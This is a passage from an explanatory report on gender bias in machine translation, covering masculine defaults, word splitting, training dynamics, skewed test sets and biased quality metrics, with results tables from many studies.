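The formula predicts this pattern, because without a cue only the prior is left, and the prior is masculine. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that masculine cues might travel through parts of the network they didn't switch off. They also didn't examine the training data, so the experiment shows a masculine default but not where it came from.

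In speech translation the training data are known for some systems, and two designs trained on the same collection of TED talks turned out very differently. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* looks at words that describe the speaker, for which the voice is the only cue. For these words, the masculine form made up on average 68% to 71% of the occurrences in the training data. To estimate each system's prior, the researchers replaced its representation of the audio with zeros, which leaves what they call the internal language model. The ranges below cover Spanish, French and Italian:

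| | Masculine preference without audio | Accuracy, feminine words | Accuracy, masculine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74–81% | 77–81% | 91–94% |
| Conformer | 63–64% | 39–50% | 73–77% |

The Transformer had the stronger masculine prior but was far more accurate for women, apparently because it made better use of the speaker's voice. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* also reports that 88% of the feminine words the Transformer produced in Spanish had a masculine form that was more common in the training data. So the same skewed data can lead to a moderate gap in one model and a very large one in another. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) likewise finds that systems whose internal representations contain little information about the speaker's gender tend to default to masculine forms.

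Another experiment, in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, changed the prior directly by subtracting the internal language model's contribution during translation and adding that of an outside language model that favours the desired gender. In a simulated test where the speaker's voice suggested one gender and the correct translation required the other, accuracy rose by 32.0 points for feminine forms and 19.7 points for masculine ones. The internal preference therefore affects the gender used in the translation, at least in these systems.

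### Too few examples

The absolute number of feminine forms may matter as well as their ratio to masculine forms, because a system that has seen a word only a few times has had little chance to learn when to use it. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* as a general difficulty with rare categories, separate from the tendency to favour common ones. In the German corpus that Eluz and colleagues counted, an occupation appears in the feminine only about 34 times on average in a million sentence pairs.

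What data to collect depends on whether the problem is the ratio of feminine to masculine examples or the number of feminine examples. Doubling a corpus without changing its make-up doubles the number of feminine examples but leaves the ratio the same, so it would not help if the ratio were the whole problem.

There is some evidence that more training examples make a system more accurate on feminine subjects. Wisniewski and colleagues ran their French test on mBART, a multilingual model trained on at least a hundred times as many English sentences as their own system. mBART got 61% to 65% of feminine subjects right, about twice as many as their system, and did about as well on masculine subjects. But mBART also has eight times as many adjustable numbers, and the balance of its training data may be different, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having more examples.

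In extreme cases, a system may never produce a rare form. In their earlier study of translation into Italian, Manna and colleagues found that two models, Llama2 and TowerBase, never translated "mechanic" as the feminine *la meccanica*, whatever the pronoun.

### Words in pieces

Translation systems also tend to split feminine job titles into more pieces than masculine ones. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues suggested that this could add to gender bias. A system that stores *Arzt* as one unit can learn about it directly, but it has to build *Ärztin* from fragments that it also uses in other words, and only one of those fragments may indicate gender.

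The results from Wisniewski and colleagues fit this suggestion. They grouped their sentences by the number of pieces in the French job title:

| Pieces in the French noun | Feminine subject: "her" | Feminine subject: "his" | Masculine subject: "his" | Masculine subject: "her" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.569 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.547 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.295 | 0.546 | 0.038 |
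| 4 or more | 0.176 | 0.289 | 0.544 | 0.039 |

"Her" was the more likely pronoun only when the feminine noun wasn't split. For masculine nouns, splitting made almost no difference, perhaps because the system would have written "his" anyway. However, unsplit nouns are also the most frequent, so the table can't show whether splitting or rarity does the harm. Researchers have since tried to separate the two effects in experiments.

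Splitting could do harm by cutting words in inconsistent places. The French feminine ending *-euse* came out as the piece "euse" in 199 of the test nouns and as "use" in 208, so the system had to learn two different pieces as signs of the same feminine ending.

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Gender Learning in Speech Translation*, trained systems on the same data but divided the target text in two different ways. Some systems used byte-pair encoding, a common method that keeps frequent words whole, while others wrote one character at a time. On MuST-SHE, the character-based systems were more accurate on feminine forms by 10 points in Spanish, 12 in French and 3 in Italian, although their BLEU scores were slightly lower.

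This complicates the idea that splitting words into more pieces is worse, since a character-based system splits every word as finely as possible. Splitting masculine and feminine forms the same way seems to help. Written in characters, *amigo* and *amiga* differ in one letter, and a system can apply what it learns about that letter to words whose feminine forms rarely appeared in its training data.

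### Occupation as a shortcut

The ratio of masculine to feminine forms in the training data differs from word to word, and for some occupations the feminine form is more common. Suppose the feminine form of "nurse" is four times as common as the masculine. A masculine cue of strength 3 then triples the odds of the masculine form from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of 0.43, so the system writes the feminine form and mistranslates a sentence about a man. Imbalance in individual words can therefore lower accuracy for either gender. Overall accuracy is lower for women than for men if mostly masculine words are more common, or more imbalanced, than mostly feminine ones.

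Occupation and gender are linked in the training text, but the link is irrelevant once the source gives the person's gender. It can also slow down a system's learning to use cues such as pronouns. If 90% of the doctors in the data are men and 90% of the nurses are women, a system can get nine examples in ten right from the occupation alone and needs the pronoun only for the tenth. In their survey, Savoldi and colleagues call this an opportunity for "shortcut learning" and add that data alone rarely determine what a system learns. They cite work on multilingual systems in which a network shared by all languages kept less of the source's gender information than separate components for each language did, which put feminine forms at a disadvantage.

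The Spanish results from Attanasio and colleagues show both an occupational preference and a general masculine one:

| Accuracy in Spanish | Women, stereotypically female jobs | Women, stereotypically male jobs | Men, stereotypically male jobs | Men, stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 76% | 39% | 95% | 80% |
| mT0 | 37% | 12% | 94% | 86% |

Both models did better when the person's gender fitted the stereotype for their job. But mT0 translated most women as men even in jobs like nursing, so stereotypes about occupations can't explain its whole gap. The researchers measured the models' output but did not compare it with counts of each occupation in the training data.

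### Masculine forms come first

A system also learns to translate the two genders at different times. In the 2022 study, Savoldi and colleagues saved a copy of each speech translation system after every pass through the training data and tested each one on MuST-SHE. About 70% of the speakers in the training data are men.

Accuracy on masculine forms was near its final level after 15% of training, and then stayed between about 70% and 80%. Accuracy on feminine forms rose later and less steadily. The systems that used byte-pair encoding favoured masculine forms from the first pass, with about 65% accuracy on masculine forms and 40% on feminine ones. In French and Italian, the character-based systems started at about 50% on both and came to favour masculine forms as training went on.

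Research on text translation may explain this order. In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) found that a neural system first learns what text in the target language looks like, and only later gets better at translating the source. Such a system would favour masculine forms before it could use a cue to correct that tendency. This explanation is inferred from two separate studies, neither of which tested it directly.

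Because systems learn feminine forms late, stopping training too early could leave them less accurate on those forms. Savoldi and colleagues stopped training once the loss on a separate set of talks had not improved for five passes. Although those talks were balanced between male and female speakers, feminine accuracy in the character-based systems still appeared to be rising when training ended. BLEU had levelled off by around the twentieth pass, so it did not reflect this improvement. The researchers did not continue beyond those five passes, so it is unknown whether longer training would close the gap.

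When the words of the sentence showed the person's gender, masculine and feminine accuracy rose together but stayed 10 to 20 points apart. When the speaker's voice was the only cue, accuracy swung widely. The character-based Italian system got 11% of feminine forms right in these cases after nine passes through the training data, and 60% after 36.

Nouns were an exception. In French, accuracy on feminine nouns stayed at about 40% throughout training, even when the sentence contained a cue. The systems almost always got masculine nouns right from early on. The researchers think the systems rely on stereotypes for words like "scientist" and "professor".

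One of their Spanish examples is about an older sister who became "a master at getting things done". Early in training, the byte-pair system correctly translated "a master" as *una maestra*. It later switched to *un maestro*, and finally to *un amo* and *un dueño*, masculine words for an owner. The character-based system, trained on the same talks, changed from *un maestro* to *una maestra* and kept it.

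## How could unbalanced test sets steer developers towards one gender?

A test set can affect which system people use, even though it plays no part in training. Developers train many versions of a system and choose among them by their test scores. If most of the test cases are masculine, they may choose a version that does worse on feminine ones.

Developers use test scores to make several choices. During training, they save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best on a development set, which is a test set used while the system is still being built. They also compare scores to choose settings, such as how fast the network learns, and to compare finished systems before a release. They use automatic scores to discard poor sentence pairs from training data and to pick the best of several candidate translations.

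Gaido and colleagues saw a risk that choosing a checkpoint with the standard development set for their TED talks could reward a biased system, because that set had the same male majority as the training data. They therefore built a new set of 20 talks, balanced between men and women.

### When the balance changes the winner

Suppose a developer has to choose between two systems with these invented results:

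| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine cases right | 95% | 88% |
| Feminine cases right | 50% | 80% |
| Score with ten masculine cases per feminine one | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Score with equal numbers | 72.5% | 84.0% |

A scores higher on the skewed test set and B scores higher on the balanced one. If *m* is the masculine share of the test cases, A scores 95*m* + 50(1 − *m*) and B scores 88*m* + 80(1 − *m*). A is 7 points better on masculine cases and 30 points worse on feminine ones, so it scores higher overall when 7*m* > 30(1 − *m*), that is, when *m* is above 30/37, or about 81%. This is a little over four masculine cases for each feminine one.

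A milder imbalance would leave B ahead. The Spanish versions of FLORES and NTREX, for example, have nearly two masculine nouns for each feminine one. At two to one, the imbalance reverses the choice of system only if one system's lead on masculine cases is more than half its deficit on feminine ones. A system that is better for both genders scores higher whatever the balance.

Real systems sometimes involve such a trade-off. Gaido and colleagues compared a speech translation system that had only the audio with one that also received a tag giving the speaker's gender. In Italian, the audio-only system got 80.5% of masculine forms and 33.6% of feminine forms right, while the tagged one got 63.7% and 69.8%. By these figures, the audio-only system would get more forms right overall on any test set with more than about 68% masculine forms.

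Men speak 71% of the segments in the Italian training data. On a test set with that share of masculine forms, the audio-only system would score higher than the tagged system, about 67.0% to 65.5%. With equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms, the tagged system scores higher, about 67% to 57%. In French, the masculine share would have to exceed 88% for the audio-only system to score higher, so the tagged system would lead on either kind of test set.

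A much smaller imbalance is enough to steer developers towards one gender when the source is ambiguous. Suppose a system writes the masculine with probability *p*, and a share *m* of the reference translations are masculine. It matches the reference with probability *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*). Whenever *m* is above one half, this is highest at *p* = 1, so the system scores best by always writing the masculine. For example, if 65% of the references are masculine, a system that always writes the masculine scores 65%, while one that writes it 65% of the time scores only 54.5%.

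Choosing A is arguably right if the skewed test set reflects what people translate. In 1,100 cases, with ten men for every woman, A makes 100 errors and B makes 140. But 50 of A's errors are on the 100 women, compared with 20 of B's. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants the fewest errors or similar accuracy for both genders, and a single overall score doesn't show this trade-off.

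### Why BLEU barely registers gender errors

The calculations above use a score that counts only gendered cases. BLEU covers all the words, and few of them carry a person's gender.

A test set might have 1,000 sentences of 20 words each, with one gendered word in 20 of the sentences. BLEU combines the matches for sequences of one to four words, so an error in the middle of a sentence spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four. A system that gets only those 20 gendered words wrong would still score about 99.7 out of 100. Its score would drop by the same amount if it had used 20 harmless synonyms instead.

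Bentivogli and colleagues measured the effect on MuST-SHE, where every sentence contains at least one gendered word. Their systems' BLEU scores were only 1.8 to 3.6 points lower against "wrong" references, which had every gendered word switched to the other gender, than against the correct ones.

They also compared two versions of a system that transcribes speech and then translates the text, one of which received a tag for the speaker's gender. In Italian, the tag raised the share of correct feminine words about the speaker from 15.9% to 43.0%, while BLEU went from 24.1 to 23.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. MuST-SHE is close to balanced, but balancing a test set does little good if the score hardly responds to gender. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have had no reason to prefer the tagged version.

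Gaido and colleagues found the same with larger gains. Fine-tuning separate models for male and female speakers raised gender accuracy in Italian from 56.3% to 87.0% but BLEU only from 27.5 to 27.8. A text translation system had the highest BLEU score in their comparison, 33.6, but a gender accuracy of 51.5%. It worked from transcripts, so it had no access to the speaker's voice.

A version that handles gender better can also get a lower overall score. *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic* (2018) describes two ways of continuing to train a system on 900,000 sentences with gender labels. The first raised BLEU by two points on gender-sensitive sentences but lowered it by 0.38 overall. A developer who checked only the overall score would have rejected it. The second, which used a lower learning rate, did better on both measures, so the overall loss was avoidable.

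Choosing a checkpoint by BLEU carries a similar risk, because feminine accuracy can keep rising after BLEU levels off. Savoldi and colleagues saw this in the speech translation systems they tracked during training.

When developers use BLEU, the gender balance of the test set probably matters less than the 2023 hypothesis suggests. The larger problem is that they can choose a system while knowing almost nothing about how it handles gender.

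Using a better score to choose a system also can't help if every candidate has the same fault. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) reports WinoMT results for more than 19 systems entered in WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The systems translated into Czech, German, Polish or Russian, and all of them consistently relied on misleading associations, such as the one between doctors and men, instead of the context.

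### Learned metrics that favour masculine translations

Developers increasingly score translations with neural networks. Quality estimation metrics take a source sentence and its translation and output a score, without needing a reference translation. Some, such as CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, are built for this purpose. Others are general language models prompted to rate translations.

A metric of this kind may itself favour one gender, which can skew a developer's choice even on a balanced test set. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 metrics on translations from English into up to eight languages. They used pairs of professional translations that differ only in gendered words, so any score difference within a pair must come from those words.

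For sentences that don't give the person's gender, they divided the feminine translation's score by the masculine translation's score. A fair metric would give a ratio of 1. Most metrics scored the masculine version significantly higher in most languages. The preference grew with model size in both the CometKiwi family and the open language models. Most metrics also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, although only the neutral ones add no information about gender.

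*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with some newer metrics. Most ratios were between 0.96 and 1, but one version of CometKiwi had a ratio of 0.90 in French. The newer MetricX models and a GPT-4.1 mini metric also favoured the masculine.

Zaranis and colleagues then used sentences that do give the gender, such as one beginning "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked as". Only one translation is right, and the metric makes an error if it doesn't score that one higher. They also tested cases where the cue is in the previous sentence. The table gives averages over eight languages for five of the metrics. A ratio of 2 means the error rate for women is twice the rate for men.

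| Metric | Errors, cue in the sentence | Ratio, women to men | Errors, cue in the previous sentence | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 19% | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XXL | 8% | 1.32 | 20% | 5.47 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 28% | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 44% | 2.64 |

The ratios in the last column can depend on how the metric was given context. The first four metrics normally read one sentence at a time, so the researchers added the previous sentence to the source and a machine translation of it to the output. When they added the English sentence to both instead, CometKiwi 22 made more errors (28%), but its ratio was 0.84. Translating the context mostly improved its accuracy for men. The researchers suspect that the translated context pushed the metric towards the masculine.

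A ratio near 1 can also mean that a metric is barely sensitive to gender. Mistral 7B, a small language model, had an average ratio of 0.996 on ambiguous sentences. But when the gender cue was in the previous sentence, it gave the right and wrong translations the same score 85% of the time.

Developers mostly use these metrics on machine output, so Zaranis and colleagues also tested seven of them on translations from Google Translate. They kept only pairs in which both translations had the correct gender and similar BLEU scores. All seven metrics made more errors for women than for men, between 1.17 and 1.96 times as many. CometKiwi 23 XXL, which had slightly favoured women on the human translations, made 1.62 times as many errors for women on the machine translations.

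The cause of the preference is unclear, because neither study traced it to the metrics' training data. The metrics may have learned it from masculine forms in that data, but confirming this would need a separate test.

### From a biased metric to a biased system

A difference of a few percent in score can have a larger effect when a developer discards translations that score below a cut-off. Zaranis and colleagues used CometKiwi 23 XXL to score Italian translations of ambiguous sentences. A typical cut-off of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones, although they were equally correct.

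At these rates, filtering would multiply the ratio of masculine to feminine examples by 75/63, or about 1.19. A collection with ten masculine examples for each feminine one would end up with nearly twelve, and a balanced one would become 54% masculine. A metric that favors masculine examples could therefore skew training data as well as evaluation. However, the researchers did not train a system on the filtered sentences, and these rates come from one metric and one language.

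They did test the choice among candidates. TowerInstruct, a language model for translation, produced 50 candidate translations of each ambiguous sentence in six languages, and a metric picked the best. The researchers counted how often the output contained the gendered words of the masculine or the feminine reference:

| How the translation was chosen | Masculine lead in matches |
|---|---|
| The model's single most likely word at each step | 45.7 |
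| Best of 50 by CometKiwi 22 | 46.8 |
| Best of 50 by CometKiwi 23 XXL | 43.5 |

According to the paper's introduction, this use of metrics amplifies gender bias, but the results are mixed. One metric slightly increased the masculine lead and the other reduced it, and most of the lead existed before either metric was used. CometKiwi 23 XXL had the stronger masculine preference on matched pairs but produced the smaller lead. Real candidates differ in many ways besides gender, so a metric's preference between matched pairs may be a poor predictor of which candidate it will pick.

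Jang and colleagues propose a correction. Their system, FairQE, uses a language model to find words whose translation depends on gender and to write versions of the translation in the other forms. An ordinary metric then scores every version. If the scores differ when they shouldn't, FairQE gives more weight to a second score, from a language model with instructions to judge gender fairly. For an ambiguous sentence, that weight is

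*w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*)

where *b* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a feminine translation scores 0.80 and its masculine version 0.85. Then *b* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.2. If the language model gives the feminine translation 0.90, its final score is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.82.

With CometKiwi 22, this method raised the feminine-to-masculine ratio in Italian from 0.979 to 0.992. For Hindi sentences with a stated gender, the share of pairs in which the correct version scored higher rose from 55.3% to 74.0%. Agreement with human ratings of German translations also improved. But some masculine preference remained, and the method adds several language model calls for each translation.

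Metric developers can also test for the problem before anyone relies on their metrics' scores. At WMT in 2025, Filandrianos and colleagues presented GAMBIT+, a test set for gender bias in quality estimation. According to WMT's *Task description*, outsiders can submit test sets designed to expose weaknesses in metrics, and all participating metrics must then score them.

### The missing experiment

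No published study appears to have changed only the gender balance of a development or test set and then checked which system scored best. Gaido and colleagues came closest by using a balanced development set, but they did not compare the checkpoints it selected with those the standard set would have selected. This half of the 2023 hypothesis therefore rests on argument. The evidence on learned metrics supports a related mechanism, in which the metric's scores are biased rather than the test set.

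The experiment would take fairly little compute, because it requires no new training. Researchers could take the saved checkpoints of one system and score them on two development sets that differ only in the number of masculine and feminine cases. If masculine and feminine accuracy peak at the same checkpoint, that checkpoint will score highest on both sets. If feminine accuracy peaks later, as the results on speech translation suggest it might, an earlier checkpoint could score highest on the set with more masculine cases. The same method would work for comparing different systems.

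### Reporting scores by gender

The simplest remedy is to report masculine and feminine accuracy separately. Apart from random variation, A would still score 95% and 50%, and B 88% and 80%, whatever the balance of the test set. A developer who still wants one number can average the two accuracies, which gives the same result as a balanced test set.

However, a skewed test set may contain too few feminine cases for a reliable score. With 100 cases, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 points. With 28 cases, roughly the number of feminine nouns in the English FLORES data, the standard error is over 9 points. Muller and colleagues recommend that the creators of test sets report their gender balance, which would at least warn developers of this problem.

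Paired sentences, like those used for minimal pair accuracy, solve this problem because the masculine and feminine groups are equal in size and similar in difficulty. MT-GenEval, one of the test sets that Zaranis and colleagues used, includes such pairs with human translations.

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues recommend testing both general quality and gender, since a system can improve on one and get worse on the other. WinoMT has no reference translations, so developers who use it need a second test set to measure general quality. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) warns that a large negative ΔG is as undesirable as a large positive one. A developer who picked the system with the lowest ΔG could choose one that mistranslates references to men.

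Even separate scores for each gender can hide errors that cancel out. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) tested how systems translate first-person statements in texts about different products. Systems with balanced overall scores were still biased towards one gender for some product categories and towards the other for others.

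## How large are the measured gaps between masculine and feminine translation?

In a study from March 2026, Manna and colleagues tested three language models on English sentences whose pronouns show a worker's gender, and compared them with three conventional systems from their earlier work. The six systems chose the right gender in Italian for 70% to 83% of the men and 21% to 52% of the women. Other tests have found much smaller gaps, and a few have found none or a small advantage for women. The size of the gap depends largely on whether a test scores the gendered words or the whole sentence, and on whether the source gives a gender cue.

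### Commercial systems in 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues ran the first large comparison, using WinoMT to test Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN on up to eight languages. Performance was better for men in 30 of the 31 combinations of system and language, with ΔG ranging from 6.4 points (Google, French) to 49.4 points (SYSTRAN, Arabic).

Microsoft's German system was the exception, with a ΔG of zero and the highest accuracy in the study, 74.1%. It still relied on stereotypes, since its ΔS was 30.2. A research system for French had a ΔG of only 2.6, but it got the gender right 49.4% of the time.

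They also put "pretty" before the nouns for women in the test and "handsome" before the nouns for men, which raised Google's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%. So the system could produce many of the forms it had been getting wrong when a strong enough cue was right next to the noun.

### English to Italian in 2026

The March 2026 study has more recent figures, also from WinoMT. The last column is minimal pair accuracy.

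| Model | Men right | Women right | Gap (points) | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 57.5 | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 55.8 | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 20.9 | 36.7% |
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 49.5 | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 37.8 | 30.2% |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 36.7 | 38.5% |

The first three are language models of the same size and design. Llama2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama2 with further training on monolingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks. The other three are conventional translation systems, and their figures come from the group's earlier study, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), which introduced minimal pair accuracy.

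In the paired sentences, Llama2 got the gender right for about 25% of the women, but it got both the woman and the man right in only 13% of the pairs. So in nearly half of the pairs where it got the woman right, it got the man wrong. Nearly three quarters of the pairs it got right involved stereotypically female jobs. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* reports a similar pattern for the conventional systems, in which feminine pronouns made a difference only for jobs associated with women.

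When the sentences gave no gender cue, Llama2 and TowerBase produced the masculine about 85% of the time, and TowerInstruct 75%.

Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women by 29 points over TowerBase and lowered it for men by 5.5. Manna and colleagues describe this as a redistribution instead of a uniform improvement, though the gain for women was much larger than the loss for men. Some of the loss for men may not come from gender errors, because sentences with no detected gender count as wrong, and their share rose from 10.3% for TowerBase to 12.8% for TowerInstruct.

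TowerInstruct's remaining gap comes entirely from stereotypically male jobs:

| TowerInstruct | Women right | Men right |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female jobs | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Stereotypically male jobs | 40.9% | 86.5% |

One of the six systems was more accurate for women than for men in stereotypically female jobs like housekeeper. The other five were more accurate for men in both stereotypically female and stereotypically male jobs.

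All six models are small by current standards and predate 2025. In the group's November 2026 study, the newer TowerPlus got both sentences right in 87.0% of Spanish pairs. Although that result is for a different language, it suggests that the Italian figures are a poor guide to newer models.

### What attention adds

As a language model writes each word, it gives every earlier word an attention weight, which determines how much the earlier word contributes at that step. Manna and colleagues also measured the weight on the pronoun while each of the three language models was writing the job title, in 195 pairs that each model had translated correctly.

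"She" generally received more weight than "he", and Manna and colleagues found the same pattern again in November. This fits the prior-and-cue account, in which models default to masculine forms and need a cue only to produce feminine ones.

However, more attention did not always mean better translation. In one of the most responsive attention heads, the weight on "she" was 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with TowerBase, which was no more accurate for women than Llama2. Accuracy improved only after instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that the model learned to find the cue in the earlier training and to use it during instruction tuning.

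They checked that the models were not simply attending to any pronoun. When a model translated the word for the other person in the sentence, the attention weight on the pronoun was 0.04 or less. This evidence is only correlational. Their later experiment, in which switching off a few heads turned many feminine choices masculine, is a better test of cause.

### The same models on real sentences

The gap is smaller when the sentences come from real talks. Rescigno and colleagues ran mBART and TowerInstruct on English sentences derived from MuST-SHE. A linguist marked the gender of each person in the English, and every Italian word that showed a gender. These are the counts of people matched across the two languages:

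| English source | Italian output | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Man | feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Woman | feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Woman | masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Gender not given | masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Gender not given | feminine | 35 | 29 |

When the English specified a person's gender and the Italian marked one, TowerInstruct got the gender right for all of the men and 93% of the women. mBART got it right for 99% of the men and 78% of the women. The gap is 7 points for TowerInstruct and 21 for mBART, compared with 21 and 37 on WinoMT.

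Part of the difference comes from scoring, because these percentages leave out undetected genders. The sentences probably matter too, since every WinoMT sentence mentions a second person and the system has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. In a talk, the cue can be as plain as the word "women". Few real texts are as tricky as WinoMT, so its gaps probably overstate how often a typical reader would see a woman translated as a man. But the figures from the talks are based on only 112 or 113 women per model.

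The F1 scores are misleading because a strong masculine default lowered the masculine score and made both models look slightly better for women than for men. TowerInstruct scored 41.3 for feminine forms and 38.3 for masculine, and mBART scored 36.9 and 35.5. Rescigno and colleagues calculate masculine precision by dividing the correct masculine forms by all the masculine forms in the output, including those for people whose gender the English doesn't give. Both models used masculine forms for so many of these people that masculine precision fell to about 30%.

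### When the source gives no gender

In the same talks, both models used masculine forms for 86% to 88% of the people whose gender was unstated, counting only those for whom the Italian marked a gender.

The masculine default is even stronger in German. *Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) tested eight systems, including Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4, on 115 nouns such as "counsellor" and "donor". For single words without context, 93% to 96% of the translations were masculine and 2% to 4% were feminine. The feminine ones were mostly for jobs like secretary and kindergarten teacher.

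They then gave DeepL and GPT-3.5 passages from Wikipedia and the European Parliament that used the nouns in the plural, for people of mixed or unknown gender. About 85% of the translations were masculine, about 15% were neutral, and almost none were feminine. The neutral translations were mainly of words like "travellers", which have a common neutral plural in German. Since the masculine plural is the traditional German form for a mixed group, a human translator might often have chosen it too.

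Basque is a genderless language, so a sentence about a worker often gives no cue to the worker's gender. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and had 15 systems translate them into Spanish and 14 of those systems translate them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, yet the systems used masculine forms for housekeepers more than 20 times as often as expected from the employment figures. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms.

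The Basque study tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all from 2025 and among the newest general models in these tests. All three defaulted to masculine forms, but the Basque sentences contain no gendered pronouns, so the results don't show how accurately these models translate references to a woman when the source identifies her as one. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. No test of the leading models released in 2026 has turned up, so the size of their gap is unknown.

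### Are whole sentences about women translated worse?

A translation can have the right gender throughout and still be poor. To test for this, researchers write two versions of a sentence that differ only in gender, translate both, and compare the quality scores.

*MT-GenEval* (2022) compares masculine and feminine translation in three unnamed commercial systems, using English sentences from Wikipedia. BLEU was higher for the masculine versions by 6.0 to 15.3 points in seven languages, but by less than half a point in Arabic. The average gap was 9.6 points, or 11.0 without Arabic.

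These gaps are large, but much of the BLEU gap could come from gender errors alone, because BLEU also counts gendered words and these sentences have a lot of them. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of the Italian translations that averaged 4.6 gendered words per sentence of about 25 words, so a system that uses masculine forms for a woman can get several words wrong at once.

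A native German speaker read 50 sentence pairs with especially large BLEU differences in either direction. In most pairs, the translations also differed in parts unrelated to gender. For example, a research system translated "I wanted my mother back" into German that meant "I took care of my mother". When "father" replaced "mother", the German meant "I wanted my father", which is closer to the source. Quality can therefore differ beyond the gendered words, but one reader and 50 extreme cases can't establish how often it does.

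Translating into English gives a cleaner test, because the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence usually have the same correct translation. For example, Spanish *Yo soy un alcohólico* and *Yo soy una alcohólica* should both become "I'm an alcoholic". For *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues had people translate 325 short English sentences into other languages, in masculine and feminine versions. They then used Meta's NLLB-200 to translate both versions back into English from 26 languages.

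The masculine versions scored an average of 3.8 points higher on spBLEU, a form of BLEU that works across languages. The gap was 24 points for Arabic, 14.9 for Latvian and 13.4 for Swedish. For Lithuanian, Thai, Czech, Dutch and German, the feminine versions did about as well or slightly better.

This is better evidence of a quality gap than a comparison of translations into Spanish or Italian, but it has weaknesses. The researchers chose many of the descriptions in the sentences because NLLB-200 had already had trouble with them. A faithful translation could also lose points for wording that differs from the reference. For example, "housewives" is a reasonable translation of *amas de casa*, but the reference has "homemakers".

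Translations from English scored about 8 points lower against feminine references than against masculine ones. The English source gave no gender, so this gap reflects the masculine default rather than worse translation of sentences about women. Thai was again an exception, with slightly higher scores against the feminine references. The researchers point out that Thai has a general word for "I" and a specifically male one, but no female one. The feminine references therefore use the general word, which is probably more common.

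*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to about 6 million sentences in eight languages. On chrF, a score based on matching characters, masculine sentences scored almost 4 points higher than feminine ones, and outputs scored over 12 points higher against masculine references than against feminine ones.

*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) found a smaller gap from English to French. Across four open language models, average BLEU was 47.2 for sentences about men and 44.2 for sentences about women. Some of this gap again comes from models defaulting to masculine forms. Five of every 13 test sentences give no gender in English, so the model gets the same source for the "male" and "female" versions. For the smallest model, Gemma2-2B, the gap was 4.7 points on those sentences but only 1.3 points on longer passages in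 which a gender cue appears later.

Sentences about people who use singular "they" scored worst, averaging 38.4. With an ordinary prompt, each of the four models used inclusive French forms such as *iel* in only 0 to 5 of 806 translations. The most effective prompt raised that count to 86 for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The Basque study found almost no quality gap. Murillo and colleagues wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, drawn from news, travel and children's texts, and translated them into Basque with 15 systems. They compared the two versions on two quality scores for each system and source language, making 60 comparisons. Only five showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, and about three would be expected by chance. The masculine versions got better scores in three of the five, and the feminine versions did in the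 other two, which were for NLLB-200 and Claude Sonnet 4 translating from English.

Three systems did better with the generic Spanish masculine, as in *los parisinos* ("Parisians"), than with the feminine in its place. This might be because the generic masculine is more common in Spanish text, though most of the study's other breakdowns showed no clear pattern.

NLLB-200 translated feminine sentences worse than masculine ones in the 2023 study, but equally well or slightly better in the study of translation into Basque. The two studies used very different sentences and languages, and may also have used different versions of the model. The gap seems to exist for some languages and kinds of sentence but not others, so I wouldn't conclude from this evidence that systems generally translate whole sentences about women worse.

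### How translation changes an author's voice

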